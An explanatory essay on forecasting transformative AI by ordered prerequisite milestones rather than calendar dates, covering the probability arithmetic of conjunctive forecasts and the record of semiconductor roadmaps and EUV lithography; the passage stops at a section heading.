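# Forecasting transformative AI by prerequisite milestones instead of calendar dates

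## Two ways to forecast transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Most forecasters predict when it will arrive, giving either a single year or probabilities for a range of years. Forecasters can instead identify the technical achievements that must come first, put them in order, and estimate how much progress would still be needed after each one. The two methods use much of the same evidence but are prone to different errors, and a government or company preparing for transformative AI would use them differently.

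In a 2016 post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky roughly defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates" a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at roughly what human workers cost. Or it could be a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly. Because these criteria concern an AI system's effects, it could qualify while lacking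 many abilities that people have.

Readers tend to imagine a smaller change than the term "transformative AI" is meant to describe. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much milder change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment, which changed far more after the original industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

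Even once the size of the change is settled, the definition is hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several definitions and finds it far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice. The word "precipitates" is also ambiguous. Suppose this year's AI would transform the economy over a decade if all research stopped, but next year's AI would do it in twelve months. The later system sets off the transition, though the earlier one would eventually have done so too. A forecaster who names a year has to decide which system counts.

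### The terms, with a house as the example

A builder is putting up a house for a family. The *goal*, the event everyone wants to forecast, is the day the family can move in. A neighbour thinks the house will be ready in June, or gives it a 70% chance of being ready by June and 90% by September. Either statement is a *date forecast*.

A *milestone* is an achievement defined well enough that observers can agree whether it has happened. "The roof keeps out the rain" is a milestone because the builder and the family would give the same answer after a storm, whereas they might disagree about whether "the house is coming along nicely." A *prerequisite* is a milestone that people must reach before they can reach a later one, as builders must lay foundations before they can put up walls. A *milestone forecast* is a claim about the order in which milestones will be reached and how far apart they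 will be.

Now suppose the builder gives up on bricklaying and orders a factory-made house. This is a *bypass*, a route to the goal that skips a supposed prerequisite. The house still needs foundations, but bricklaying turns out not to have been a prerequisite.

The builder has also signed a contract to finish by June, the same month the neighbour named. In the contract, June is a *target*, a value that people commit to reach rather than predict. The builder may have picked it mainly to win the job, and can hire more workers to meet it. A missed target is therefore weak evidence of bad foresight, and the builder may meet one more through overtime than through good prediction.

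Last, the family must give two months' notice on the flat, and this notice period is a *lead time*. The lead time of an AI safety measure is the time from the decision to adopt it until it takes effect.

People often run together four claims that the builder's schedule keeps apart:

| Claim | For the house | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When the goal arrives | The family moves in by June | July comes and the family is still in the flat |
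| What must come before it | Nobody can live there without mains power | The family moves in with a generator |
| In what order the milestones come | The kitchen goes in before the painters start | The painters start first |
| How long the gaps are | Six weeks from roof to moving in | It takes six months |

The claims about necessity and order are the easiest to confuse. Someone who has watched ten houses being built may correctly forecast that the kitchen will be installed before the walls are painted, but that doesn't mean the painting depends on the kitchen.

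### Dates with milestones inside them

Few forecasts are purely of one type. A milestone forecast becomes a date forecast when someone adds a starting date and the time between milestones. Working out the milestones behind a date forecast is harder, because forecasters often publish the year and leave the milestones implicit.

Karnofsky's forecast gave a date, but much of the reasoning behind it was based on a list of prerequisites. In 2016 he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He had looked at surveys of experts and trends in computing power but found little useful evidence in either. He relied much more on long discussions with a few technical advisors, who tried to list the most important technical challenges that remained.

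Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked on forecasts at the research group Epoch AI, were more open about their list when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them in 2025. Erdil expected AI that can do "literally everything" in remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years, or 20%, sooner. They reached these dates by counting major capabilities. Besiroglu said AI had gained about one every three years over the previous decade: first complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning with coding and perhaps mathematics. He then asked how many more AI would need, and suggested coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of images and sound as well as text.

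At one capability every three years, six or seven would arrive in the two decades to 2045. Someone who accepted the method but thought only two were missing would forecast the early 2030s. The same record also works out at one capability for every thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. Besiroglu thought that perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase remained before AI took up a sizeable share of world output, so growth in computing would allow about one more capability before it slowed. This pushed the date later. The forecast therefore depended on how many capabilities were missing and whether time or computing power sets the pace, and a reader cannot tell either from "2045" alone.

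### Two forecasts twelve years apart

Two recent forecasts show how much a calendar date can leave out. In December 2025, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 in the company's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the breadth of human thought. Almost a year later, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040, meaning that Erdil thinks it is as likely to come before that year as after. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind too, so two researchers at one company appear to be about twelve years apart.

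But they are forecasting different goals. In the podcast, Legg defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Legg used "full AGI" to mean AI that covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new theories in physics, and expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

Those three to six years allow a rough sum. If Legg's even-odds date for minimal AGI is 2028, full AGI follows between about 2031 and 2034. Moving Legg to the harder goal closes between a quarter and a half of the distance to Erdil's 2040. (Adding medians in this way is only approximate, and Legg's forecast is almost a year older than Patel's report of Erdil's.)

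A gap of six to nine years remains, and some of it may also reflect different targets, since full AGI is defined by what a machine can do and full automation by how work is actually done. Legg does not expect robots to be able to do a plumber's job in the short to medium term, and expects a further wait before they can compete with a plumber on price. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) makes the same distinction between "human-level" and "economy-level" AI, and warns that its measure of human-level AI does not directly predict automation. Social change may be slower still. *What will be left for us to work on?* estimates that the final phase of adaptation to AI will take decades, and finds that it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

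How much of this applies to Erdil depends on what "full automation" covers, and Patel's summary gives the median without defining the term. If Erdil still means everything that people can do remotely, as in 2025, physical work such as plumbing doesn't count, and most of the remaining gap reflects a real difference in expectations. If the term includes physical work, the two forecasts may be fairly close. A reasonable guess is that different goals explain at least a quarter of the original gap and quite possibly more than half. Legg has remarked that people with different timelines often use different definitions, and that in some cases Legg agrees with them about what will happen.

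Fixing both the goal and the date helps make clear that a disagreement is about expectations. Patel asked Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil traced most of the difference to whether AI systems that do AI research can keep finding large efficiencies in a fixed stock of chips, so that each improvement speeds up the next and years of progress fit into months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a long-running loop to support high confidence.

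Erdil's expectations about milestones have also changed more than Erdil's forecast date. In 2025 Erdil thought AI still seemed "very far" from being able to play an arbitrary new game from Steam, the online games shop. Besiroglu said that an AI finishing such a game, with no guides to it in the training data, would be a substantial reason to expect faster progress. By November 2026 Erdil expected that within a year AI would be able to beat any game on Steam and robots would fold laundry at about human speed. Over the same period, the forecast date moved from around 2045 to 2040. These changes could be consistent if Erdil has always believed that most of the work would remain after AI could beat the games, or if "full automation" is now the harder goal. But critics can ask about the specific milestones and check them long before 2040.

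### Three tests

For some decisions, it may be more useful to know which lesser capabilities will arrive before transformative AI, in what order, and how far apart, than to know when transformative AI itself will arrive. Suppose that AI becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that an effective screening system for DNA orders takes two years to set up. Planners need an earlier, visible achievement that comes at least two years before the dangerous one. The year in which AI transforms the whole economy matters little for this decision. The order of capabilities also matters because, as Hannah Fry suggested when she interviewed Legg for Google DeepMind, an AI might become good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethics. Two worlds could reach transformative AI in the same year but differ in which of these abilities came first.

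A legislature setting a budget or a student choosing a field still needs some idea of the year. A list of milestones in order, without estimates of the time between them, is also of little use to the family that must give two months' notice. One test of the two methods is therefore *use for safety planning*, meaning whether a forecast gives people a signal they can act on early enough to prepare.

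The two methods can also be compared on *accuracy*. Nobody can yet score forecasts of transformative AI, because it has not arrived, but people can score forecasts of nearer events. Todd (2026) did this in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, for an 18-month period in which most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. A date forecast's score depends on how far off the year was and whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. A milestone forecast's score depends on whether the order held, whether the gaps were about right, and whether anyone found a way around a milestone. The comparison has to account for how easily each forecast could have been wrong. For example, "Minimal AGI will come before full AGI" is certain to be right, because anything that meets Legg's definition of full AGI also meets his definition of minimal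 AGI.

The remaining test is *resistance to gaming*. Gaming means meeting the wording of a milestone without having the ability it stands for. If a contract pays a builder when "the roof is on", the builder can lay the tiles loose and collect the money. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI developers face the same temptation with benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems.

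*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) tries to design a measurement that holds up better. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares each AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It calls for private test questions, because a system that repeats answers it has already seen shows little, and for outside audits of both the tasks and the results. It also acknowledges that several faculties, including learning and attention, lack good tests. Legg, a co-author, has proposed a further step for any system that passes a standard set of tasks. A team with full access to the system's inner workings gets a month or two to find an ordinary cognitive task at which it fails. If they find one, the system is not minimal AGI. This would be much harder to game than a fixed benchmark,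 but it would also be slower and more expensive, and the team would have to judge what people can "typically" do.

Date forecasts can be gamed too, because someone still has to decide whether transformative AI has arrived. A company with a loose enough definition of AGI can announce it whenever it likes.

AI has only a short record on which to run these tests, so it helps to look at fields with longer ones. Semiconductor manufacturers, NASA and DARPA (the US Department of Defense's research agency) all wrote down technical milestones in advance, often with dates, so later observers can compare the plans with what happened. They also offer a useful contrast, since the chip industry planned successive generations of a product, NASA rated the maturity of individual technologies, and DARPA set performance goals for research that might fail.

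In all three fields, though, managers could move money and engineers to a late prerequisite, or cancel the project. Some of the apparent foresight in these fields will therefore have come from people working to hit targets. Individual AI companies can manage their projects this way too, but nobody can do it for AI as a whole. Many organisations pursue different routes at once, and any of them may find a bypass that the others did not plan for. The managed fields' failures are probably more relevant to AI than their successes, because if planners with that much control still got the dates or the order wrong, AI forecasters have little reason to expect to do better.

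## What a list of prerequisites implies about probability and timing

If a goal needs every prerequisite on a list, it logically cannot be reached before the last one is met. For example, a family whose house needs foundations, a roof and mains power cannot move in until all three are finished. They may have to wait longer, because the list may leave something out.

When a goal can be reached by several routes, each route has its own list of prerequisites. A forecaster finds the latest date on each list, because a route is complete only when all its prerequisites are met, and then picks the earliest of those dates, because one complete route is enough. For example, if bricklayers and roofers would finish a brick house in August, while a factory could deliver a complete one in July, on foundations that will be ready in April, then the earliest the family can move in is July.

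These two steps move the forecast in opposite directions, and the effect can be large. Suppose five milestones have independent dates, each following a bell-shaped distribution with a median of 2035 and a standard deviation of five years, so each has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 2030 and 2040. If the goal needs all five, the median date for the last one is five to six years after 2035. If any one milestone is enough to reach the goal, the median date for the first is five to six years before 2035. Using the milestones' median date as the goal's would therefore be wrong by more than five years in either case.

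### Five likely steps and an unlikely goal

Suppose a goal has five prerequisites, each 60% likely to be met by a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all five are met by then is 0.6^5, or about 8%.

AI milestones are unlikely to be independent, because they share causes such as investment, computing power and the number of good researchers. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the fast world, each of five prerequisites independently has a 95% chance of arriving in time, and in the slow world each has a 25% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is should give each prerequisite 60%, the average of the two. The chance of all five arriving in time is about 77% in the fast world and 0.1% in the slow one, which averages to about 39%. That is about five times the 8% the forecaster would get by multiplying the five 60% forecasts together.

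If we don't know how the prerequisites are related, the joint chance could be anywhere from zero to 60%. It would be 60% if all five depended on a single breakthrough and arrived together, and it could be close to zero if they competed for the same engineers, so that success with some meant failure with others.

Multiplying *conditional* probabilities works in all these cases. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given that A has happened. In the two-world example, reaching each milestone raises the chance of reaching the next because it is evidence that the world is fast.

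| Milestones already reached | Chance that the world is fast | Chance of the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| One | 79% | 80% |
| Two | 94% | 90% |
| Three | 98% | 94% |
| Four | Over 99% | 95% |

Multiplying the last column gives 39% again. Lowering the later figures because they look overconfident next to the initial 60% makes the result too low. A forecaster who raises each probability only half as far above 60% as the evidence warrants, for example, gets about 19% for all five, half the correct answer.

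### A forecast of 0.4%

The best-known use of this method on AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a paper that Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The milestone in the contest was roughly AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is harder to reach than transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stress that AI could make massive progress and still fall short. They break the milestone into ten steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

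| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Manufacturers produce cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
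| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Few of these probabilities look extreme on their own. Their geometric mean is about 58%, which means that ten steps with that probability each would give the same product. For the whole list to have a 50% chance, the geometric mean would have to be 93%.

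Critics of the paper raised an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, had made years earlier about a political forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Two more stages at 50% each would have left him a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky inferred that the chances for the last two stages were something like 90% and 80%.

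Yudkowsky called the pattern the "multiple-stage fallacy" and traced it to three errors. Forecasters multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages succeeded, and even those who know they should assume this find it hard to imagine how much those successes would change their minds. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list will make almost anything look unlikely.

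Yudkowsky's worst example of the multiple-stage fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that the estimate did use conditional probabilities, and that it left out other routes because one seemed far likelier than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, and that this works better than guessing the total. Kaufman wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method "all the time".

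These examples support the method in general more than its use on transformative AI. A business can count how many of last month's visitors went from one page to the next, so its conditional probabilities come from thousands of cases. Forecasters can't use counts to estimate the probability of low running costs given that people invent AGI algorithms by 2043, because they have no sample of worlds in which that happened.

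Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that multiplying ten probabilities tends to give a low answer, and they ask whether their framework is a trick. They argue that it isn't, because the steps are general enough to cover many technical routes and the probabilities really are conditional. For example, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster in a world on course for transformative AGI than they otherwise would, so their 46% for that step is far above their unconditional estimate. They also expect a higher risk of war and regulation in such a world, which lowers their probabilities for other steps. They estimate a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, so much of their pessimism about 2043 comes from the short deadline.

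This answers the claim that multiplying the stages is a mistake. It doesn't settle whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted the probabilities far enough, and the step about depressions suggests how hard that is. They put the risk of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year in a world on track for transformative AGI, or about 10% over twenty years, and treat only part of that risk as enough to cause a fatal delay. But a world in which AI was close to doing nearly all human work cheaply would have an economy unlike any in the historical record, and figures near the historical average may not apply to it. This step has little effect on the total, which would still be 0.4% if the step's probability were raised from 95% to 100%. The same difficulty with a step put at 16% or 40% could change the total severalfold.

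Treating each step as a gate that AI either passes or fails can also underestimate the probability of success, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose AI needs a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, and a forecaster expects chips and software to supply a hundredfold each, with even odds that each gain is above or below that. If the two are independent, the chance that both reach a hundredfold is 25%. But if software gains a thousandfold, chips need only gain tenfold. Counting such combinations, the chance of a 10,000-fold gain is 50%, assuming symmetrical uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. With five such contributions, the gate method gives about 3%, but the correct answer is still 50%.

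The paper avoids part of this problem by combining hardware and software efficiency in its running-cost step and by considering a wide range of possible computing needs. It is less convincing on the five kinds of derailment. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, but military rivalry could also increase AI funding. The list has a step only for the first effect, although a forecaster could allow for the second in the earlier steps.

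### What later events have changed

As of December 2026, AI has not completed any of the five technical steps as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant them, because each concerns AI that can do nearly all human work. No one can yet score the five derailment steps either. But some of the reasoning behind the estimates is already out of date.

The clearest case is the running-cost step, which has the lowest probability of the ten. The paper compares AI with the computation it attributes to the human brain and concludes that cost efficiency has to improve at least 100,000-fold. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, commonly for less than $25 per hour of human work replaced. For that kind of work, the price is already low enough, 17 years before the deadline. Comparisons with the brain are therefore a poor guide to what a particular job will cost, although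 this doesn't show that AI could do every job at that price.

Self-driving cars, an example of slow progress in the paper, have also improved, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. They are weaker evidence about the step on learning speed, because training them took many years and huge fleets, while a teenager learns to drive at least as fast. The steps on robots and on chips and power have not yet been met, because both require production on a scale far beyond today's.

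Setting the first three steps to 100% raises the product 26-fold, to about 10%. Someone who was certain that the algorithms, fast learning and low running costs would all arrive by 2043, but kept the other seven numbers, would still think transformative AGI unlikely by then.

That reader probably shouldn't keep the other seven numbers, though. Each step is judged only by whether it happens by 2043, so it counts the same if it happens in 2027, with sixteen years left to build robots and factories and to recover from a war or a recession, or in 2042, with one year left. Later steps become more likely if the early ones come soon, and a forecaster must track dates as well as yes-or-no outcomes to account for this.

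### When a milestone narrows the forecast

The date of the goal is the date of a milestone plus the gap that follows it. Suppose the milestone's date has a standard deviation of five years, and the gap has one of two years and is independent of the date. The squares of the standard deviations add, so the goal's standard deviation is the square root of 25 plus 4, or about 5.4 years. Once the milestone arrives, only the gap remains uncertain, and the goal's standard deviation falls to two years.

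If instead the milestone's date has a standard deviation of two years and the gap has one of five, the uncertainty about the goal still starts at 5.4 years but falls only to five when the milestone arrives. The milestone may still be an impressive achievement, but reaching it does little to narrow down when the goal will come. Erdil's forecast seems to be of this kind, since nearly all the wait for full automation, and probably most of the uncertainty, comes after AI can beat any game on Steam.

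If the gap is related to the milestone's date, the milestone gives more information. The conditions that delay a milestone, such as a shortage of computing power, may also slow the work that follows. In the first example, a correlation of 0.5 between the milestone's date and the length of the gap would raise the goal's initial standard deviation to about 6.2 years, but reduce it to about 1.7 years once the milestone's date is known. Each year that the milestone is late also adds about 0.2 years to the expected gap, so a milestone that comes five years late delays the expected date of the goal by about six years.

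Forecasters can also learn from a milestone's absence. Suppose the milestone's median date is 2035, with the same five-year standard deviation, and the goal is expected to follow an average of four years later, in 2039. If 2035 ends without the milestone, the earlier half of the distribution is ruled out, and the expected dates move to about 2039 for the milestone and about 2043 for the goal. A date forecast without milestones gives readers much less reason to revise it before the goal arrives or the forecast date passes.

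The milestones closest to the goal tend to narrow a forecast most, because the least work remains after them. But they also leave the least time to act, so an earlier milestone may be a better signal for safety planning, even though the time between it and the goal is less certain. This depends on how long the safety measure in question takes to put in place.

### When the goal arrives without the milestone

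All of this assumes that the milestone is a prerequisite. Suppose instead that there are five routes to the goal, each equally likely to get there first, and one of them skips the milestone. A planner who waits for the milestone before acting then has a 20% chance of acting too late, however precisely forecasters have estimated the time between the milestone and the goal.

Treating the five routes as equally likely to reach the goal first is convenient, but it may overstate how reliably the milestone precedes the goal. When the milestone is the slow part, researchers have a reason to look for a way around it, so the route that skips it may well be faster than the others. If that route is twice as likely to finish first as each of the other four, there is a one-in-three chance that the goal arrives without the milestone.

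The possibility of a bypass also changes what people should conclude when a milestone fails to appear. Suppose forecasters think there is a 20% chance that the winning route will skip the milestone. On the other routes, they give the milestone a 75% chance of appearing by 2035, and they don't expect any route to reach the goal before then. If the milestone hasn't appeared by 2035, the chance that the winning route will skip it rises from 20% to 50%. This is because the ordinary routes began with 80% of the probability and keep a quarter of it, which leaves them with the same 20% as the routes that skip the milestone. The delay is still partly good news, because the ordinary routes are running late. But the longer the milestone fails to appear, the more likely it is that the goal will arrive without it.

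Watching more than one milestone can reduce the risk of getting no warning. If two milestones each have a one-in-five chance of being bypassed, and those chances are independent, there is only a 4% chance that both will be bypassed. If the same new technique would bypass both, the chance is still 20%. A long list of milestones that all depend on the same technical approach may therefore offer little more protection than a single milestone.

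Whether something counts as a prerequisite also depends on the goal. Cheap robots are necessary for AI to do nearly all valuable work, which is what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set out to forecast. They may not be necessary under Karnofsky's definition, which AI could meet through scientific research alone if it could use existing laboratory equipment. Mass-produced robots could arrive only after that outcome, so a planner worried about it could not rely on them as a warning.

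### What needs records

Probability theory can be used to check a forecast for contradictions and hidden assumptions. A forecast is inconsistent if it makes the goal more likely by 2040 than one of its true prerequisites, and five 60% forecasts can't be combined into 8% without assuming something about how the five are related. Probability theory can also show which unknowns matter most. In the examples here, these were how strongly the milestones' dates were related, how uncertain the gaps were, and how often the route that reached the goal first skipped a step.

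Theory cannot supply those values. Estimating them requires comparing old plans with what happened to see whether a delay to one milestone went with delays to the rest, how widely the actual gaps spread around the planned ones, and how often engineers reached the goal without a step the planners had thought essential. The figures from one field still may not apply to another. The chip industry is a good place to start because it published detailed lists of the technical problems it had to solve and the years by which it needed the solutions.

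## Semiconductor roadmaps compared with what the industry built

For decades, manufacturers improved computer chips mainly by shrinking the transistors, or tiny electrical switches, inside them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. This became known as Moore's law, and people now usually put the interval at 18 months to two years. By the 1990s, keeping up this pace required many companies to have new lenses, chemicals and measuring instruments ready at about the same time.

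The US Semiconductor Industry Association organised a shared plan, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, in 1992, with new versions in 1994 and 1997. Each version covered the next 15 years. In 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) describes the method. A central committee proposed headline values for each year, such as the spacing of the wires on a memory chip. Twelve working groups, covering fields such as chip design and factory operation, then each worked out what its field would have to deliver. In 2001 the groups had 839 volunteer members, more than half of them from chip makers. If the committee moved a headline value forward by a year,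 the table rows that depended on it moved too, unless a working group objected.

The groups coloured each cell of their tables white if manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody knew of a solution that a factory could use. The committee also counted a technology as in production once two companies had reached 10,000 parts a month. The result was a long list of milestones, each with a forecast year and a rough statement of confidence.

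### The wall at 100 nanometres

Contributors used the term "red brick wall" for the place where the red cells piled up. In 1999 they expected it at the 100-nanometre (nm) generation of chips, which they thought the industry would reach by 2005. Two years later they thought it could come as early as 2003, because chips were shrinking faster than planned. They still expected it at the same generation, so a planner watching for the 100 nm generation only had to revise how soon to be ready.

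One of the main problems was that the insulating layer inside each transistor had become so thin, at less than 2 nm, that current leaked through it. The 2001 edition of the ITRS listed likely remedies: a different insulating material, which low-power chips might need by around 2005, and transistors with more than one gate (the part that turns the current on and off), perhaps by 2007. Both worked, but Intel did not sell its first chips with the new insulator until 2007, or its first with multi-gate transistors until 2012. Contributors had by then revised the multi-gate date to 2010 or 2011, according to *Logic device scaling trend in ITRS 2007* (2008).

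The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition IRC Overview* (ITRS, 2013) described both remedies as widely used, along with strained silicon, which lets current flow more easily. Although one long-running trend stopped at the wall, the industry got past it by roughly the means its experts had proposed, about two and five years after the dates they first gave.

### Clock speeds

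A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second, measured in billions (gigahertz, or GHz). Until 2000 the roadmap's contributors assumed that clock speed would double with each generation of chips. Their short-term projections were good. The trade site Design & Reuse reported in 2001 that processors were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the 1999 edition had projected for that year.

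Over longer periods, the clock-speed projections were far too high. The 2001 edition projected 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. In both years the fastest processors on sale ran at about 5 GHz, and most desktop chips were slower, so the 2016 figure was nearly six times too high. Later editions repeatedly lowered the expected growth rate, which was about 17% a year in the 2005 edition. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) cut it to about 8%, and it was cut again to 4% in 2011. The 2007 cut was still too small, because growth of 8% a year from that edition's starting figure of 4.7 GHz for 2007 gives 9.4 GHz in 2016, compared with the actual 5 GHz or so.

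The same 2001 tables, which were far off on speed, predicted the size of chip features well. They put the half-pitch of memory chips, which is half the distance from one wire to the next, at 22 nm in 2016, and leading memory makers had reached about 20 nm by then.

Size and speed had improved together because smaller transistors switch faster. They stopped improving together because manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage enough to keep smaller, faster transistors cool. The contributors noted in 2001 that high-performance processors were on course within 15 years to draw 25 times the power a chip's packaging could handle, and they left it to designers to close the gap. They had correctly identified the prerequisite, but the speeds they published assumed that someone would meet it. They didn't build a cap on total power into the clock-speed projection until 2007.

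Chip makers responded by putting several processors on one chip, which gave more computing power without a faster clock. They still haven't brought a 10 GHz processor to market, so a forecast that treated one as a prerequisite for today's AI would have been wrong.

### Forecasts or targets

The contributors could reply that they never forecast 28.8 GHz. They wrote in 2001 that they had compiled the roadmap "in the spirit of a challenge", and that treating every number in it as certain would be a serious mistake. The 2013 committee went further, calling the roadmap "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. It added that red numbers were only warnings, not targets.

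The 2001 roadmap's summary describes the tables as the "current best estimates" of when technologies would arrive. The committee deliberately used its headline values as a business incentive, to offset the working groups' caution. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) explains that the transistor figures in the 2007 edition likewise came from a model that started with the performance the industry wanted.

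A number in the tables could therefore be an estimate, a target or a warning, and readers had little besides its colour to judge which it was. If the clock speeds were targets, the misses are excusable, but the numbers lose most of their value to a supplier deciding whether to invest. A fairer test of the roadmap would count how often the industry met the numbers in white, yellow and red cells on time. If it met most of the yellow ones and few of the red ones, the colours were useful forecasts even where the numbers were not.

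Cases are easier to judge when companies publicly named a year and spent their own money to meet it. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is the best documented of these.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography is the step that puts the circuit pattern onto a chip. A machine shines light through a patterned plate (the mask) onto a disc of silicon (the wafer) coated with light-sensitive chemicals called resist. Finer patterns generally need shorter wavelengths of light. In the early 2000s the most advanced machines used ultraviolet light at 193 nm, and the industry hoped to move to extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at about 13.5 nm.

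Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines were very hard to build. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, and even the mask is a mirror. To make the light, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Work on the technology began in the 1980s, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). In 1997 Intel and its partners set up a research consortium, EUV LLC, which aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. In 2004 it had a prototype and many unsolved problems.

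Paul McLellan, writing on the industry site SemiWiki, listed the industry's later forecasts for EUV. In 2003 the industry expected to be using it by 2009, in 2005 by 2011, and in 2006 by 2013. The forecast later moved to 2015. Levinson (2009), in *Extreme ultraviolet lithography's path to manufacturing*, thought manufacturing was possible "as early as 2013". Volume production began in 2019, according to Yen, in *EUV lithography*.

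| Year of forecast | Year given for production | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2009 | 6 years | 16 years |
| 2005 | 2011 | 6 years | 14 years |
| 2006 | 2013 | 7 years | 13 years |
| 2009 | 2013 at the earliest | 4 years | 10 years |
| 2017 | By 2019 | 2 years | 2 years |

For the forecasts up to 2009, the actual wait for EUV was two to three times as long as expected. Between 2003 and 2006, the expected date moved back four years, so the expected wait grew by a year. The 2017 forecast, which was the plan leading chip makers had that July, was correct.

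The pessimists' forecasts were no more accurate. VerWey quotes researchers who said in 2005 that EUV was "headed for failure", and a conference speaker who predicted that nobody would ever make a profit from it. McLellan listed the delays and concluded that EUV would never work economically. By 2024, all of the most advanced AI chips depended on it.

Halfhill (2003) reported in *Intel Gets Extreme in 2009* that, as of February 2003, Intel planned to mass-produce chips with EUV in 2009, after a pilot in 2007 or 2008. IBM belonged to the same consortium but declined to name a year. It said nobody knew when the machines would be widely available, how soon manufacturers could make enough defect-free blanks for the masks, or whether the next version of conventional lithography, which used 157 nm light, would last longer than expected.

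Samsung and TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, sold the first EUV chips in 2019, and Intel followed in 2023. IBM's first two uncertainties were among the main causes of the delay. Its third was half right, because an older technique did last longer than expected, but that technique was the existing 193 nm lithography and not 157 nm, which never reached production. IBM's answer was the better guide to what happened, though it was also safer to give because it named no year. Someone deciding in 2003 whether to build a factory around EUV could have learned from IBM's list only that it was too early to rely on the technology, which was good advice.

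### Whether the obstacles held up better than the dates

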